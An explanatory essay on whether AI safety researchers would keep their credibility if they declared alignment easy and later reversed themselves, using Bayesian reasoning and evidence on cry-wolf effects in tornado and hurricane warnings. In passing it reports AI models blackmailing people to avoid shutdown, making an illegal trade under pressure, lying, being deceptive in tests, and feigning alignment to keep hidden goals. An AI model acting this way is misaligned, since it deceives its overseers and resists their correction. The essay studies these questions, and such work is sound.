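# If AI safety researchers declared alignment easy and were wrong, would anyone believe the next warning?

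## What would it mean for AI safety researchers to stand down?

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is highly capable. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, whose researchers have long warned that a capable system with the wrong goals could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that for most of the 2010s, many people working with AI thought humanity might have to solve alignment on the first attempt or perish.

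In 2025 and 2026 a handful of AI safety researchers concluded that alignment is turning out easier than they had feared, and at least one quit the work because of it. Suppose the whole field came to agree, told the public so and wound down its warnings, then discovered it had been wrong. Researchers would need the public to listen to them, perhaps urgently, when they had just told people to stop worrying.

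In a *stand-down*, a field publicly states that the danger it warns about is under control, then warns less and makes less special effort to address it. The statement itself is the *all-clear*, and a later warning that takes it back is a *reversal*. The *warner* is the person, field or institution that issues the warnings and the all-clears.

### What "alignment is easy" can mean

Researchers who call alignment easy may mean quite different things. The mildest claim is that current training methods are good enough for current models, and many people who worry about AI accept something close to it. One of them is Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what a median human would want. He still concludes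 that aligning future models is a hard, unsolved problem.

A much bolder claim is that the same methods, or close descendants, will keep working on systems far more capable than any person. Some optimists rely less on the methods than on the chance to fix failures. They think alignment may fail, even often, but that the failures will show up early enough, and do little enough damage, for developers to correct them.

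An all-clear could rest on any of these. One based only on the good behaviour of present models could become obsolete with the next generation, even if nobody had made a mistake. If it covered systems far beyond human ability, one badly misaligned system could refute it. But a headline reading "alignment is easy" would omit the distinction, and the public would probably hold the field to the broadest version.

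### Who has moved towards an all-clear

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the research organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, has made the most direct case. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (Garriga-Alonso, 2025) starts from the classic story about loss of control. Developers cannot measure exactly what they want, so they train a system hard on a measurable stand-in and end up with one that values something people don't. Garriga-Alonso argues that if this story were right, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results) should have made models behave worse. Instead, in Garriga-Alonso's view, models have become smarter and better at doing what their developers meant as its use has increased.

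In much of the post, Garriga-Alonso reinterprets evidence that others had found alarming. In a test by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI models, a model playing a stock trader made an illegal insider trade while its colleagues pressured it for results. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model reasonably guessed that its bosses wanted the trade and wanted to be able to deny it. He points to a finding that the rate of such conduct fell to nearly 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He also cites an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. Training a model against the detector cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

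One can object that today's models behave well because they are too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. Garriga-Alonso answers that they are also too weak to hide their intentions. Models write out their reasoning before they act, and by his account nobody reading it had found a model scheming to take over the world. He expects each generation of models to help supervise a slightly stronger successor, and concludes that present tools "will probably suffice".

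In a passage that Transformer quotes, he also argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He says models cost too much, improve too slowly during training, and have so far advanced too smoothly for that. The argument assumes, without saying so, that somebody will notice each failure, say that it matters, and persuade the people who can pay for a correction or order one. If the field had lost its credibility by mistakenly declaring alignment easy, repairs would come more slowly, which would weaken the optimists' own case.

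Garriga-Alonso acted on his view by leaving an AI safety job in December 2025, telling Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. But in the post he admits that he is not fully convinced, invites readers to attack his argument, and wants developers to keep taking the obvious precautions and watching for signs of trouble. He proposes that others turn to different problems, including factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, and bioterrorism.

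David Dalrymple's change of mind was larger, at least in numbers. In January 2026 Dalrymple, then a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to Transformer, the new figure holds even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. He gave his reasons that month in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a written debate with Gabriel Alfour. Models learn from an enormous body of human writing before anyone shapes their behaviour. Dalrymple argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models grasped what it means to be good and stopped merely mirroring human values. Alfour doubts that any human or machine has found such a concept of good. He notes that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how they are asked,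 and he distrusts beliefs that people form over long hours talking with models.

In a second dialogue from that month, Vals' *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), Dalrymple recalls posting some 14 years earlier that he was not worried about AI risk. The game-playing system AlphaGo then persuaded him that dangerous strategic skill could develop without wisdom, and he formally retracted the comment. Now he is tempted to withdraw the retraction. His first reversal did not stop ARIA from putting him in charge of a £59 million research programme. This is weak evidence that researchers can give a mistaken all-clear and still be trusted, since hardly anyone can have been relying on a forum comment.

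By the summer of 2026, Dalrymple had left ARIA and become even more confident. He put the risk below 5% on *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He thought that two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had been steps in the wrong direction and that a later one, Fable 5, was back on track. His evidence comes largely from his own conversations with models, and he concedes that he cannot transfer it to anyone else. That would be a serious weakness in a public all-clear, because listeners would have to take it on trust.

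Dalrymple's low figure also doesn't cover the gradual disempowerment of biological humans, which he regards as inevitable and not necessarily bad. A minister who heard "under five percent" would probably take it to mean that people stay in charge. Dalrymple still calls for effort, and in the January dialogue with Vals he described a risk of 5–8% as unacceptable. He still works on alignment, using a different approach, while a colleague runs the ARIA programme.

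### Why the field has not followed

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agrees with a good deal of this. Early in 2025 he was nervous enough about the misbehaviour of models trained with heavy reinforcement learning to write an internal memo about it. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says the memo has not held up well. Anthropic measures alignment with automated audits, in which one AI system tries to lure the model into misconduct and another judges the result. On that measure, the Claude models of September and November 2025 did much better than those of May. Fairly simple additions to training essentially eliminated one family of failures, which included blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown.

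Leike calls all this alignment "on easy mode" because researchers can still read what a model produces and judge whether it is good. Once they can't, they will be improving scores on a test they can neither inspect nor fully trust, a problem he considers unsolved. He plans to avoid facing it directly by building an AI researcher about as good as a human one, checking it while humans still can, and having it work out how to align AIs more capable than itself. He says he is more optimistic than ever, but insists that the problem, though solvable, has not been solved yet.

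Hubinger's reply considers which risks the good news bears on. At the beginning of 2024 he had listed three ways in which training might produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He put the chance at 5–10% for learning to predict human text by itself, 10–15% for training that accidentally brings out a malign character from among the many a model can imitate, and 20–25% for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. By November 2025 he had lowered the first figure, already the smallest, to 1–5%. The malign characters seen so far had been easy to spot, often because they wrote down their bad intentions. Developers had hardly begun to train on long real-world tasks. Such tasks reward a system for gathering money and influence, and a system that has acquired its own goals has a reason to feign good behaviour in training so as to keep them. If Hubinger is right, the good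 news of the past two years is weak evidence about the risk that worries him most.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that methods for supervising strong models with weaker ones had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would break down once models became very superhuman. He has also written that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that it could fall to 7% given international coordination and large investment in safety. Because the 7% estimate assumes great effort, it gives researchers no reason to stop, and a field that announced the number and stopped work would help make it wrong. Dalrymple's estimate doesn't depend on continued work in this way, because it assumes no further progress.

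The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the camps in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He finds that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes, and he rejects the idea that alignment is already good enough for AI systems to complete the remaining work. *Have we already lost?* (2026) lists among its reasons for optimism that improvised alignment methods have kept working longer than some people expected.

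A few individuals have stood down, wholly or in part, but the field has not. Since the summer of 2026 its best-known members have, if anything, become more vocal. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that in September Hubinger publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, OpenAI has since scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, raised his estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe from the 3.38% he had published a year earlier.

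It is also unclear who would announce a stand-down. The World Health Organization can declare an emergency over, but AI safety has no body with similar authority. A stand-down would more likely emerge gradually through resignations, closed grant programmes and optimistic interviews. The public might well take these as an all-clear, even with no agreed text setting out what it covered.

### What the field could lose

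Researchers who had to take back an all-clear would want public attention, research money and the trust of regulators. Public attention means that journalists and ordinary people notice the new warning and take it seriously. The money would come from governments, foundations and companies. Trust means that lawmakers and officials are willing to act on the researchers' word before they can check it themselves. Researchers could lose one of these and keep the others. A foundation can hire someone to read the technical evidence, while most voters will never read it. An official who believes the warning may still hesitate to defend a costly rule on the authority of people who recently called it unnecessary.

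All three depend partly on *credibility*, or how far listeners believe a source. Credibility depends on how competent listeners think the source is and whether they trust its motives for speaking. A mistaken all-clear would most obviously damage the field's reputation for competence. People already dispute the field's motives. Garriga-Alonso writes that people working on a problem "have an incentive to make it seem bigger", because their jobs and self-importance depend on it. Axios reported that when Hubinger gave his figure in September, many people took it for either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

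An all-clear could make researchers' motives look better or worse, depending on who employs them. Independent researchers who declare their own problem solved give up grants and standing, which makes them look honest. Researchers at an AI company would be declaring their employer's product safe. If they all later reversed themselves, a cynic could say that the independent researchers wanted their funding back and that the company's researchers had been promoting its product all along.

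### Two histories that are easy to confuse

A reversed all-clear begins with a *false reassurance*, an all-clear that proves wrong. It may also include a *miss*, a harm that came without a warning or after an all-clear. People who fear for the field's credibility often think of the boy who cried wolf, but he never tells the villagers that the wolf has gone. His story is about *false alarms*, warnings not followed by the harm they warned of, and the *cry-wolf effect*, a weaker response to a warning because earlier ones were false alarms.

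Listeners who have heard repeated false alarms learn that the warner raises the alarm too readily, so they have grounds to discount its next warning. If they have instead been falsely reassured, they learn that the warner can be too slow to see danger, which is a reason to doubt its next all-clear but not obviously its next warning. They may also draw the cruder conclusion that the warner can't tell danger from safety, and ignore it altogether.

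If AI safety researchers warned for years, stood down and then warned again, they would have a record of both warnings and reassurance. Nobody can yet fairly count the prediction that AI may cause human extinction as a false alarm, because the period it covers has not ended. An all-clear would settle the question early, because the researchers themselves would be telling the public that the danger they had long described was not serious. When they warned again, they would be asking the public to believe that the old warnings had been right and the all-clear was the mistake.

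Much would depend on what prompted the new warning. If an AI system had already done serious harm, nobody would need persuading that the danger was real, though people might look elsewhere for advice about it. If the warning rested on laboratory results, with no visible harm yet, the public would have heard the same researchers say that there was a danger, then that there was none, then that there was one again, with no event to judge these claims by.

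## How should a reasonable listener treat a warning from someone who earlier gave the all-clear?

Most people who hear a warning about AI can't check the evidence behind it, so they judge it partly by who is speaking. If the speaker once told them not to worry, that can be a reason to pay less attention now, depending on what they suspected beforehand. Someone who thought the speaker was exaggerating the danger for money may have good reason to take the new warning more seriously than they would have taken earlier ones.

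Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how large these effects can be. A listener starts with a prior, the chance they gave to danger before hearing anything. They then estimate how often they would hear a warning if the danger were real, and how often if it weren't. If the two rates are equal, the warning should not change their belief. The more the rates differ, the more their belief should change.

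Imagine 1,000 situations, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, so that the prior is 10%. A competent and honest warner gives a warning in 90% of the dangerous situations and, by mistake, in 10% of the safe ones. That makes 90 correct warnings and 90 false alarms. A listener who fully trusts the warner should therefore respond to a warning by putting the chance of danger at 50%. Even complete trust gets no further than that, because safe situations are so common that they produce as many warnings as dangerous ones. (The numbers are only for illustration. Nobody knows the equivalent figures for AI.)

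### Doubts about motives

Now suppose the listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the warner is competent and a 40% chance that the warner is an alarmist, who warns whatever happens. In the 100 dangerous situations, the listener should expect 54 warnings from a competent warner (90% of 60) and 40 from an alarmist, or 94 in all. In the 900 safe ones, the listener should expect 54 from a competent warner (10% of 540) and 360 from an alarmist, or 414 in all. The chance of danger given a warning is therefore 94 out of 508, or about 18.5%. The warning is now much weaker evidence of danger, because 400 of the 508 warnings come from an alarmist, who would have given them anyway.

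If this person gave an all-clear about an earlier situation, they can't be an alarmist, because an alarmist would never have given one. They must be a competent warner, so their new warning raises the chance of danger to 50%. This holds even if the all-clear was wrong, because even a competent warner misses one danger in ten.

This is the most encouraging result for a field that has to reverse itself, but it depends heavily on the assumption that an alarmist never gives an all-clear. Suppose instead that the alarmist gives one 10% of the time, regardless of the evidence. With no earlier all-clear, a warning now raises the chance of danger to about 19%. If the warner earlier gave an all-clear that was right, the chance rises to 39%, because a competent warner gives an all-clear in 90% of safe situations and the alarmist in only 10%. After a false all-clear, the chance stays at 19%, because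 both kinds of warner miss one danger in ten and the listener can't use the mistake to tell them apart.

An alarmist might also give all-clears deliberately, to gain trust. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) examines how one person decides whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other person can show reliability only through conduct, by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when someone benefits from exploiting a reputation built this way. A listener would therefore want to know what the person gave up by giving the all-clear. A researcher who resigned from a safety job gave up something. One who reassured people about a minor risk, but kept asking for money to deal with a major one, may have been trying to gain trust without giving up much.

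Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) adapts Sobel's approach to advisers who may be biased in one known direction. In the model, a decision maker consults an adviser who has good but imperfect evidence. An honest adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a biased one always wants the decision pushed the same way. After each decision, the decision maker learns the truth and revises their trust in the adviser before consulting them again.

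Morris proves that, whenever advice carries any information, advice against an adviser's suspected bias raises their reputation and advice in line with it lowers their reputation, whether or not the advice turns out to be right. Suppose a listener is 60% sure that a warner is honest, both honest and biased warners have evidence that is right 90% of the time, and a biased warner sounds the alarm half the time when the evidence is reassuring. By Morris's formulas, an all-clear raises the listener's trust from 60% to 75%. From the same starting point, a warning that proves right lowers trust to 59%, and a false alarm lowers it to 21%.

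The 75% holds even if the all-clear proves wrong. Morris's biased adviser sees evidence as good as the honest adviser's and gives an all-clear only when that evidence is reassuring, so an all-clear from either is equally likely to be wrong. The alarmist who gives an all-clear one time in ten ignores the evidence, which is why a false reassurance did not make that warner more credible. A listener therefore has to decide whether they suspect the field of hiding what it knows or of not looking at the evidence.

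If warnings damage a reputation and all-clears repair it, Morris's argument implies that even an honest adviser who wants influence over later decisions has a reason to give an all-clear against their own evidence. Listeners who understand this will stop learning much from all-clears. Morris shows that if the adviser cares enough about being heard later, no information gets through. An alignment researcher tired of being called a doomer could be in this position. But the temptation should be weak for anyone who thinks human extinction is at stake, because Morris can guarantee a total loss of information only when the present decision matters little compared with future ones.

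It also matters whether others can verify the evidence. Morris assumes that advisers rely on expert judgement that they cannot prove to anyone else. If advisers could later show exactly what evidence they had seen, concern for their reputation could keep them truthful. Dalrymple's conversations with models are evidence that cannot be proved to others, but Anthropic's automated audits leave records that an outsider could at least inspect.

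Listeners may suspect researchers at AI companies of the opposite bias. If a listener thinks an employee is either competent or a promoter who always gives the all-clear, a warning rules out the promoter and puts the chance of danger at 50%. That doesn't follow if the listener thinks warnings also sell the product. Morris considers advisers whom listeners suspect of bias in either direction. When the adviser can say only "danger" or "no danger", an honest one can safely tell the truth. With a finer range of possible statements, advisers cluster in the middle to avoid looking biased. Researchers who publish percentages could do the same.

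### Doubts about competence

Other listeners never questioned the field's honesty but wonder whether its members can tell danger from safety. Suppose such a listener thinks the warner is equally likely to be competent or a guesser who warns at random half the time. In the 100 dangerous situations, the listener should expect 70 warnings, 45 from the chance that the warner is competent and 25 from the chance that the warner is guessing. In the 900 safe ones, they should expect 270, made up of 45 and 225. So 70 of the 340 expected warnings, or about 20.6%, would come in dangerous situations.

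Then the warner gives a false all-clear. Competent warners give an all-clear in 10% of dangerous situations, and guessers do so in 50%. If each group judges half of the 100 dangerous situations, we should expect 5 false all-clears from competent warners and 25 from guessers. The false all-clear therefore lowers the chance that this warner is competent from one in two to 5 in 30, or one in six.

When the same person warns about something new, the listener should expect 15 warnings from a competent warner and about 41.7 from a guesser in dangerous situations. In safe situations, the listener should expect 15 from a competent warner and 375 from a guesser. Of these 446.7 warnings, 56.7 come in dangerous situations, so the warning raises the listener's estimate of the danger only slightly, from 10% to about 12.7%.

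Real listeners are likely to hold both suspicions at once. The table combines them to show which matters more to a listener who thinks there is a 40% chance that the warner is competent. The alarmist here is the strict kind, who never gives an all-clear.

| Chance the warner is an alarmist | Chance the warner is a guesser | Chance of danger after a warning, no earlier all-clear | Chance of danger after a warning that follows a false reassurance |
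|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 14.6% | 18.9% |
| 40% | 20% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 40% | 16.1% | 12.7% |

A false all-clear makes the next warning more credible only if the listener previously thought an alarmist more than twice as likely as a guesser. The false reassurance rules out an alarmist, but it also makes a guesser five times as likely relative to a competent warner (50% against 10%). Let A be the listener's initial probability that the warner is an alarmist, and G the probability that the warner is a guesser. Relative to warnings from a competent warner, uninformative warnings are proportional to A + G/2 before the all-clear, because a guesser warns only half the time, and to 5G/2 afterwards. The second quantity is smaller only if A is more than twice G. This threshold doesn't depend on the chance that the warner is competent, so it is the same for a respected field and a distrusted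 one.

The factor of two depends on the made-up error rates, but the broader conclusion doesn't. A false reassurance can help only with listeners whose main complaint was that the field always warns. Plenty of people who distrust researchers' motives have a different complaint. They may suspect opportunism, meaning that researchers say whatever benefits them at the time. If those benefits are unrelated to the danger, an opportunist's statements are no more informative than guesses. An all-clear doesn't rule out opportunism, and a false one makes it look more likely.

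### Was the all-clear wrong when the field gave it?

The all-clear may also have been right about the systems of its day, with more capable systems since bringing a new danger. A listener who doubted the warner's competence should then give the warner credit for it. In a safe situation, a competent warner gives an all-clear 90% of the time and a guesser 50%, so the chance that the warner is competent rises from 50% to about 64%. The next warning then raises the chance of danger to 25.7%, compared with 20.6% from a warner with no record and 12.7% after a false reassurance. An all-clear that was right when given strengthens the next warning for every suspected mix of alarmists and guessers in the table.

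This gives a field that reverses itself an obvious excuse. An honest researcher would say "We were right then, but the technology has changed" after a real change, and an embarrassed one would say the same after a blunder. The listener can tell the two apart only by checking what the all-clear covered. The arrival of a dangerous model that humans could no longer supervise would not disprove Leike's view that alignment is still "on easy mode", but it would disprove a claim that present methods will probably suffice for each successive generation.

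The hardest case is one in which nothing has changed except the researchers' minds. Suppose the danger is the same throughout, the all-clear and the warning rest on separate evidence of equal quality, and no event has shown which was right. For a listener who fully trusts the researchers, the all-clear lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 1.2%. The warning then raises it back to exactly 10%, where it would have been had the researchers said nothing.

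The same thing happens in both worked cases, whether the listener suspected an alarmist or a guesser. In the second case, the chance that the warner is competent also falls, from 50% to about 26%, because guessers contradict themselves far more often than competent people do. So a listener can reach the encouraging 50% from earlier only after setting aside the all-clear as evidence about the present danger. A reversal based on laboratory results alone, with no visible harm, won't automatically lead listeners to do that.

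Better evidence breaks the tie. If the warning comes from a test that is right 99% of the time, and the all-clear came from one that was right 90% of the time, the trusting listener should now put the chance of danger at 55%. Researchers who want people to believe their reversal have to explain why they know more now than when they gave the all-clear, not just say that they have changed their minds.

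### Why the reversal may come late

Experts can also anticipate how listeners will judge a reversal, and they may prefer not to contradict themselves. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996), a manager who wants to look competent makes a series of investment decisions while others watch to see how quickly the manager learns. Early on, the manager exaggerates new information, because bold moves suggest that the manager has learned something. Later the manager becomes too conservative and won't change course when new information calls for it, because a large change would now suggest that earlier decisions were mistaken. This can happen even if the manager is neither lazy nor stubborn.

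A field that had announced an all-clear would face the same pressure. Suppose that researchers who have given one suppress half of their later correct warnings and half of their later false alarms. A listener who trusts their competence should still respond to a warning by raising the chance of danger from 10% to 50%, because the suppression has reduced both kinds of warning in the same proportion. But hearing no warning should now reassure the listener less. It would lower the chance of danger from 10% to 1.2% without suppression, but only to 6% with it. If the researchers hold back until their evidence is overwhelming, a warning deserves extra weight, and the silence before it deserves even less.

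But an expert can also gain by changing position. *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change* (Li, 2007) studies an adviser who reports twice on the same question, with better evidence the second time. Able advisers are more often right at the start, so a mediocre one is tempted to repeat an early answer in the hope of looking consistently right, at the risk of being consistently wrong, which hurts a reputation most. If able advisers' evidence also improves faster, they trust their second finding enough to report it, while mediocre advisers stick to their first. Listeners can then take a change of mind as a sign of ability, even before anyone knows the truth.

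Li finds this most likely where the decision depends strongly on getting the answer right, and gives wars and major economic reforms as examples. Advanced AI seems to belong with them. The result reverses if mediocre advisers' evidence improves faster than able advisers' evidence. Both kinds of adviser then stick to their first report, which makes the second useless. It is unclear which condition fits alignment research, because better audits and tools for reading a model's internal activity could help the ablest researchers most or let the others catch up.

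### Listeners who don't fit the model

These calculations assume a listener who remembers who said what, knows how each statement turned out and has no stake in the answer, and few people meet all three conditions.

Many listeners won't have followed the record. Morris considers a new decision maker who never saw the earlier advice, so their trust in the adviser stays where it began. Someone who missed the all-clear would react to a later AI warning at 18.5% if the doubt is about motives and 20.6% if it is about competence. A field whose listeners weren't paying attention avoids the penalty for a false reassurance, but it also gets no credit for having shown that it doesn't always warn.

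Other listeners will remember a speaker's record but interpret it crudely. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) had people play a game of the kind Sobel described. In each of 20 rounds, a sender told a receiver which of two states held, the receiver acted on the message, and then the truth was revealed. Some senders were machines that always told the truth. The rest were people who gained when the receiver was wrong, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. About 27% of senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. This worked because receivers trusted a clean record more than they should have. The results fitted a model in which about three quarters of the players reasoned coarsely. Coarse receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall, but assumed they were equally likely to lie in every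 round, so they mistook four true messages for strong evidence that the sender was a machine.

The experiment concerned deliberate liars, so it is weak evidence about honest mistakes. It does suggest that ordinary listeners judge a speaker by their average record and miss subtler inferences. After a false reassurance, a field benefits if listeners infer that an alarmist would never have given it. A person who only counts how often the field was right will miss that inference and doubt the field's competence.

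Some will go further and resolve never to listen again. In the experimental game, that is sensible after a single lie because the truthful machines never make mistakes, but researchers do. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to sources whose information is unreliable, and found that the noise lets opportunists mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out. The noise also prevents the public from concluding from one mistake that an honest source is dishonest.

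Ignoring an expert for good also hurts the person who stops listening. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) study a decision maker who has only one expert to consult, such as a minister with a permanent official. They point out that if the minister ignored the official for good after one deception, as "Fool me once, shame on you" implies, both would be worse off. Both would then want to start talking again, so the threat isn't credible. How far this protects AI safety researchers depends on whether governments have anyone else to ask. Ministers who can turn to company engineers, or to safety researchers who never joined the all-clear, could do without the ones who did.

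That last group raises a different difficulty, because researchers in the same field can disagree. If most give an all-clear, a few refuse, and the danger proves real, the few were right. To a listener who doubts researchers' competence, the next warning from one of those few is worth 25.7%, while one from a colleague who joined the all-clear is worth 12.7%. To a listener who doubts their motives, the colleague's warning is worth more, because having given an all-clear shows that the colleague isn't a strict alarmist. It doesn't show that about someone who has warned all along. A listener who is told only that a statement came from "AI safety researchers" can't make either distinction. They may also see a contradiction where there is none if Garriga-Alonso reassures them one month and Hubinger warns them the next.

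Some listeners have something to lose, such as a company facing an expensive rule. The company might start out 95% sure that the field consists of strict alarmists, in which case a warning would raise its estimate of the risk only from 10% to 10.4%. By Bayes' rule, an all-clear from such people should surprise the company and lead it to give their next warning full weight. In practice, it could accept the all-clear because it liked the conclusion, then dismiss the later warning as opportunism.

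Lost credibility can matter less to an official weighing a precaution, because the decision also depends on how much a disaster would cost compared with preventing it. If the disaster would cost 20 times as much, prevention is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5%, and a warning that follows a false reassurance still leaves that chance at 12.7%. If the disaster would cost only six times as much, the threshold rises to about 17%, which a warning from a source with no record would clear but the same warning after a false reassurance would not.

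## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

They can, but the effect is usually much weaker than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, and one large study found no sign that false alarms changed what people did. Most of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, because forecasters issue thousands of warnings and everyone soon knows which were right. The evidence is relevant to AI safety because, if researchers declared alignment easy, many people would count their earlier years of warnings as false alarms.

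The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz named the cry-wolf effect in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his basic experiment, he told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock within minutes and recorded bodily signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat. He then cancelled the shock and later repeated the threat. The volunteers showed less fear the second time, and he used the drop to measure how much credibility the threat had lost. Some of the drop may have come from people getting used to the laboratory. The experiment also didn't measure willingness to take precautions.

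*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) reviews earlier work on industrial alarms and reports that operators who hear many false alarms trust the system less, react more slowly and respond less often. But an unreliable warning can still be better than none. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites driving-simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with a warning system than without one, even when more than 20% of its warnings were false.

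Even well-judged warnings will often be false alarms if the disaster would cost far more than the precaution. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, work this out for the fable. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour, while a wolf that eats three sheep costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his warnings could then be false. Tornado forecasters in the United States face a similar choice, and about three quarters of their warnings are false alarms.

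### Do people shelter less where tornado warnings are often wrong?

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 by the local false-alarm ratio, the share of an area's warnings that no tornado followed. Where that ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more, other things being equal. This is the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. But Simmons and Sutter had no record of what the victims did when they heard the warning, so they inferred from the casualties that people had ignored it.

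For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 residents of counties that had had a tornado warning within the past month. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The researchers estimated that the odds of taking protective action fell by about 18% for every ten-percentage-point increase in a county's false-alarm ratio.

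The residents didn't seem to know that ratio. Asked to rate how common false alarms were in their area on a scale from one to ten, about 65% answered one or two, although the official ratio in most areas was above 50%. Their own impression of the ratio also didn't predict whether they took shelter. Perhaps people learn from experience to take warnings less seriously without keeping count. But a survey of this kind can't rule out that the counties with many false alarms differ in some other way that affects behaviour.

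A much larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, later found no such link. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four online surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents estimated their local false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, but it was about 87%. The actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action after a warning. If the estimate by Trainor and colleagues held in the Southeast, the odds of protective action would be about 86% lower in a county where every warning was a false alarm than in a county with no false alarms. The surveys were large enough to detect that difference, but their estimates showed slightly more protective action where false alarms were more common.

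The two studies differ in ways that might explain this. Trainor and colleagues questioned people soon after a warning, while Lim and colleagues relied on what members of an online panel remembered. Warnings also reached many more people through phone alerts and social media in 2016, when Lim and colleagues ran their surveys, than at the time of the earlier study. Neither explanation has been tested, so the size of the effect on behaviour remains uncertain.

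People also disagree about what a false alarm is. About 41% of the people Trainor and colleagues questioned described a justified warning of something that didn't happen as forecast. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7% described a siren test or a malfunction. If a survey doesn't define the term, people who report how often false alarms happen are therefore counting different things.

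Lim and colleagues found that, surprisingly, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly *more* likely to take shelter. This may be because people who follow warnings closely act on them more often and probably also notice more of the false ones. People who thought the alerts were accurate were also more likely to take shelter, but how accurate people thought the alerts were was almost unrelated to how common they thought false alarms were. Many respondents evidently didn't count a false alarm as an inaccurate forecast.

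*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) is consistent with that second finding. Ripberger and colleagues asked people how they would respond to a hypothetical warning. Those who thought the system was error-prone had less trust in the National Weather Service, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves. An early version of the work, presented in 2013, described a sample of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the service.

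The respondents seem to have counted missed tornadoes against the forecasters' warnings as well as their all-clears, which is a bad sign for a field that has given a false all-clear. But they only said what they would do, and people's accounts of their own reactions can conflict. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, 58% agreed that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% agreed that it made them more critical of those warnings.

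### Near misses and plain mistakes

In the summer of 1996, the governor of South Carolina twice ordered people to leave the coast, first for Hurricane Bertha and then for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 271 people in two South Carolina resorts. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that 76% had made the same choice both times. Evacuation therefore rose after a false alarm, but Fran was the stronger storm, and it is unknown how many people would have left for it if Bertha had never come.

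When asked about the next hurricane, about a third of respondents said they would leave, 21% said they would stay and 48% said it depended. Only a few of those who said they would stay blamed the earlier false alarms. The largest group thought their homes were safe, or at least safer than anywhere else. Of those who said they would stay, 81% had also stayed for both earlier storms.

But Dow also concluded that officials had lost credibility. Only 6–8% of people named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15–18% for the Weather Channel. Fewer than 2% of those who said "it depends" would let an official order decide. Dow and Cutter did all their interviews after the second storm, so the evidence that credibility declined is weaker than the evidence that behaviour held up. Still, people can evidently doubt the authorities and take the hazard seriously, provided they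 have another source of information.

It probably helped that both hurricanes were real and had hit somewhere nearby. A near miss like that can show people how close they came to disaster, or persuade them that they will always escape. According to Dillon's *Close encounters*, it can make people more or less likely to prepare, depending partly on the kind of near miss.

A warning issued when there was no danger seems more damaging. In Carnation, a town in Washington State, dam-failure sirens have repeatedly gone off by mistake. Nautilus' *Crying wolf in an age of alarms* describes how the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and waited for residents who never came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real, even though she knew waiting was probably the wrong decision. A single town is weak evidence, but the contrast with South Carolina makes sense,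 because people learn little about a forecaster's competence when a hurricane changes course, but they learn that a siren is broken when it sounds for no reason.

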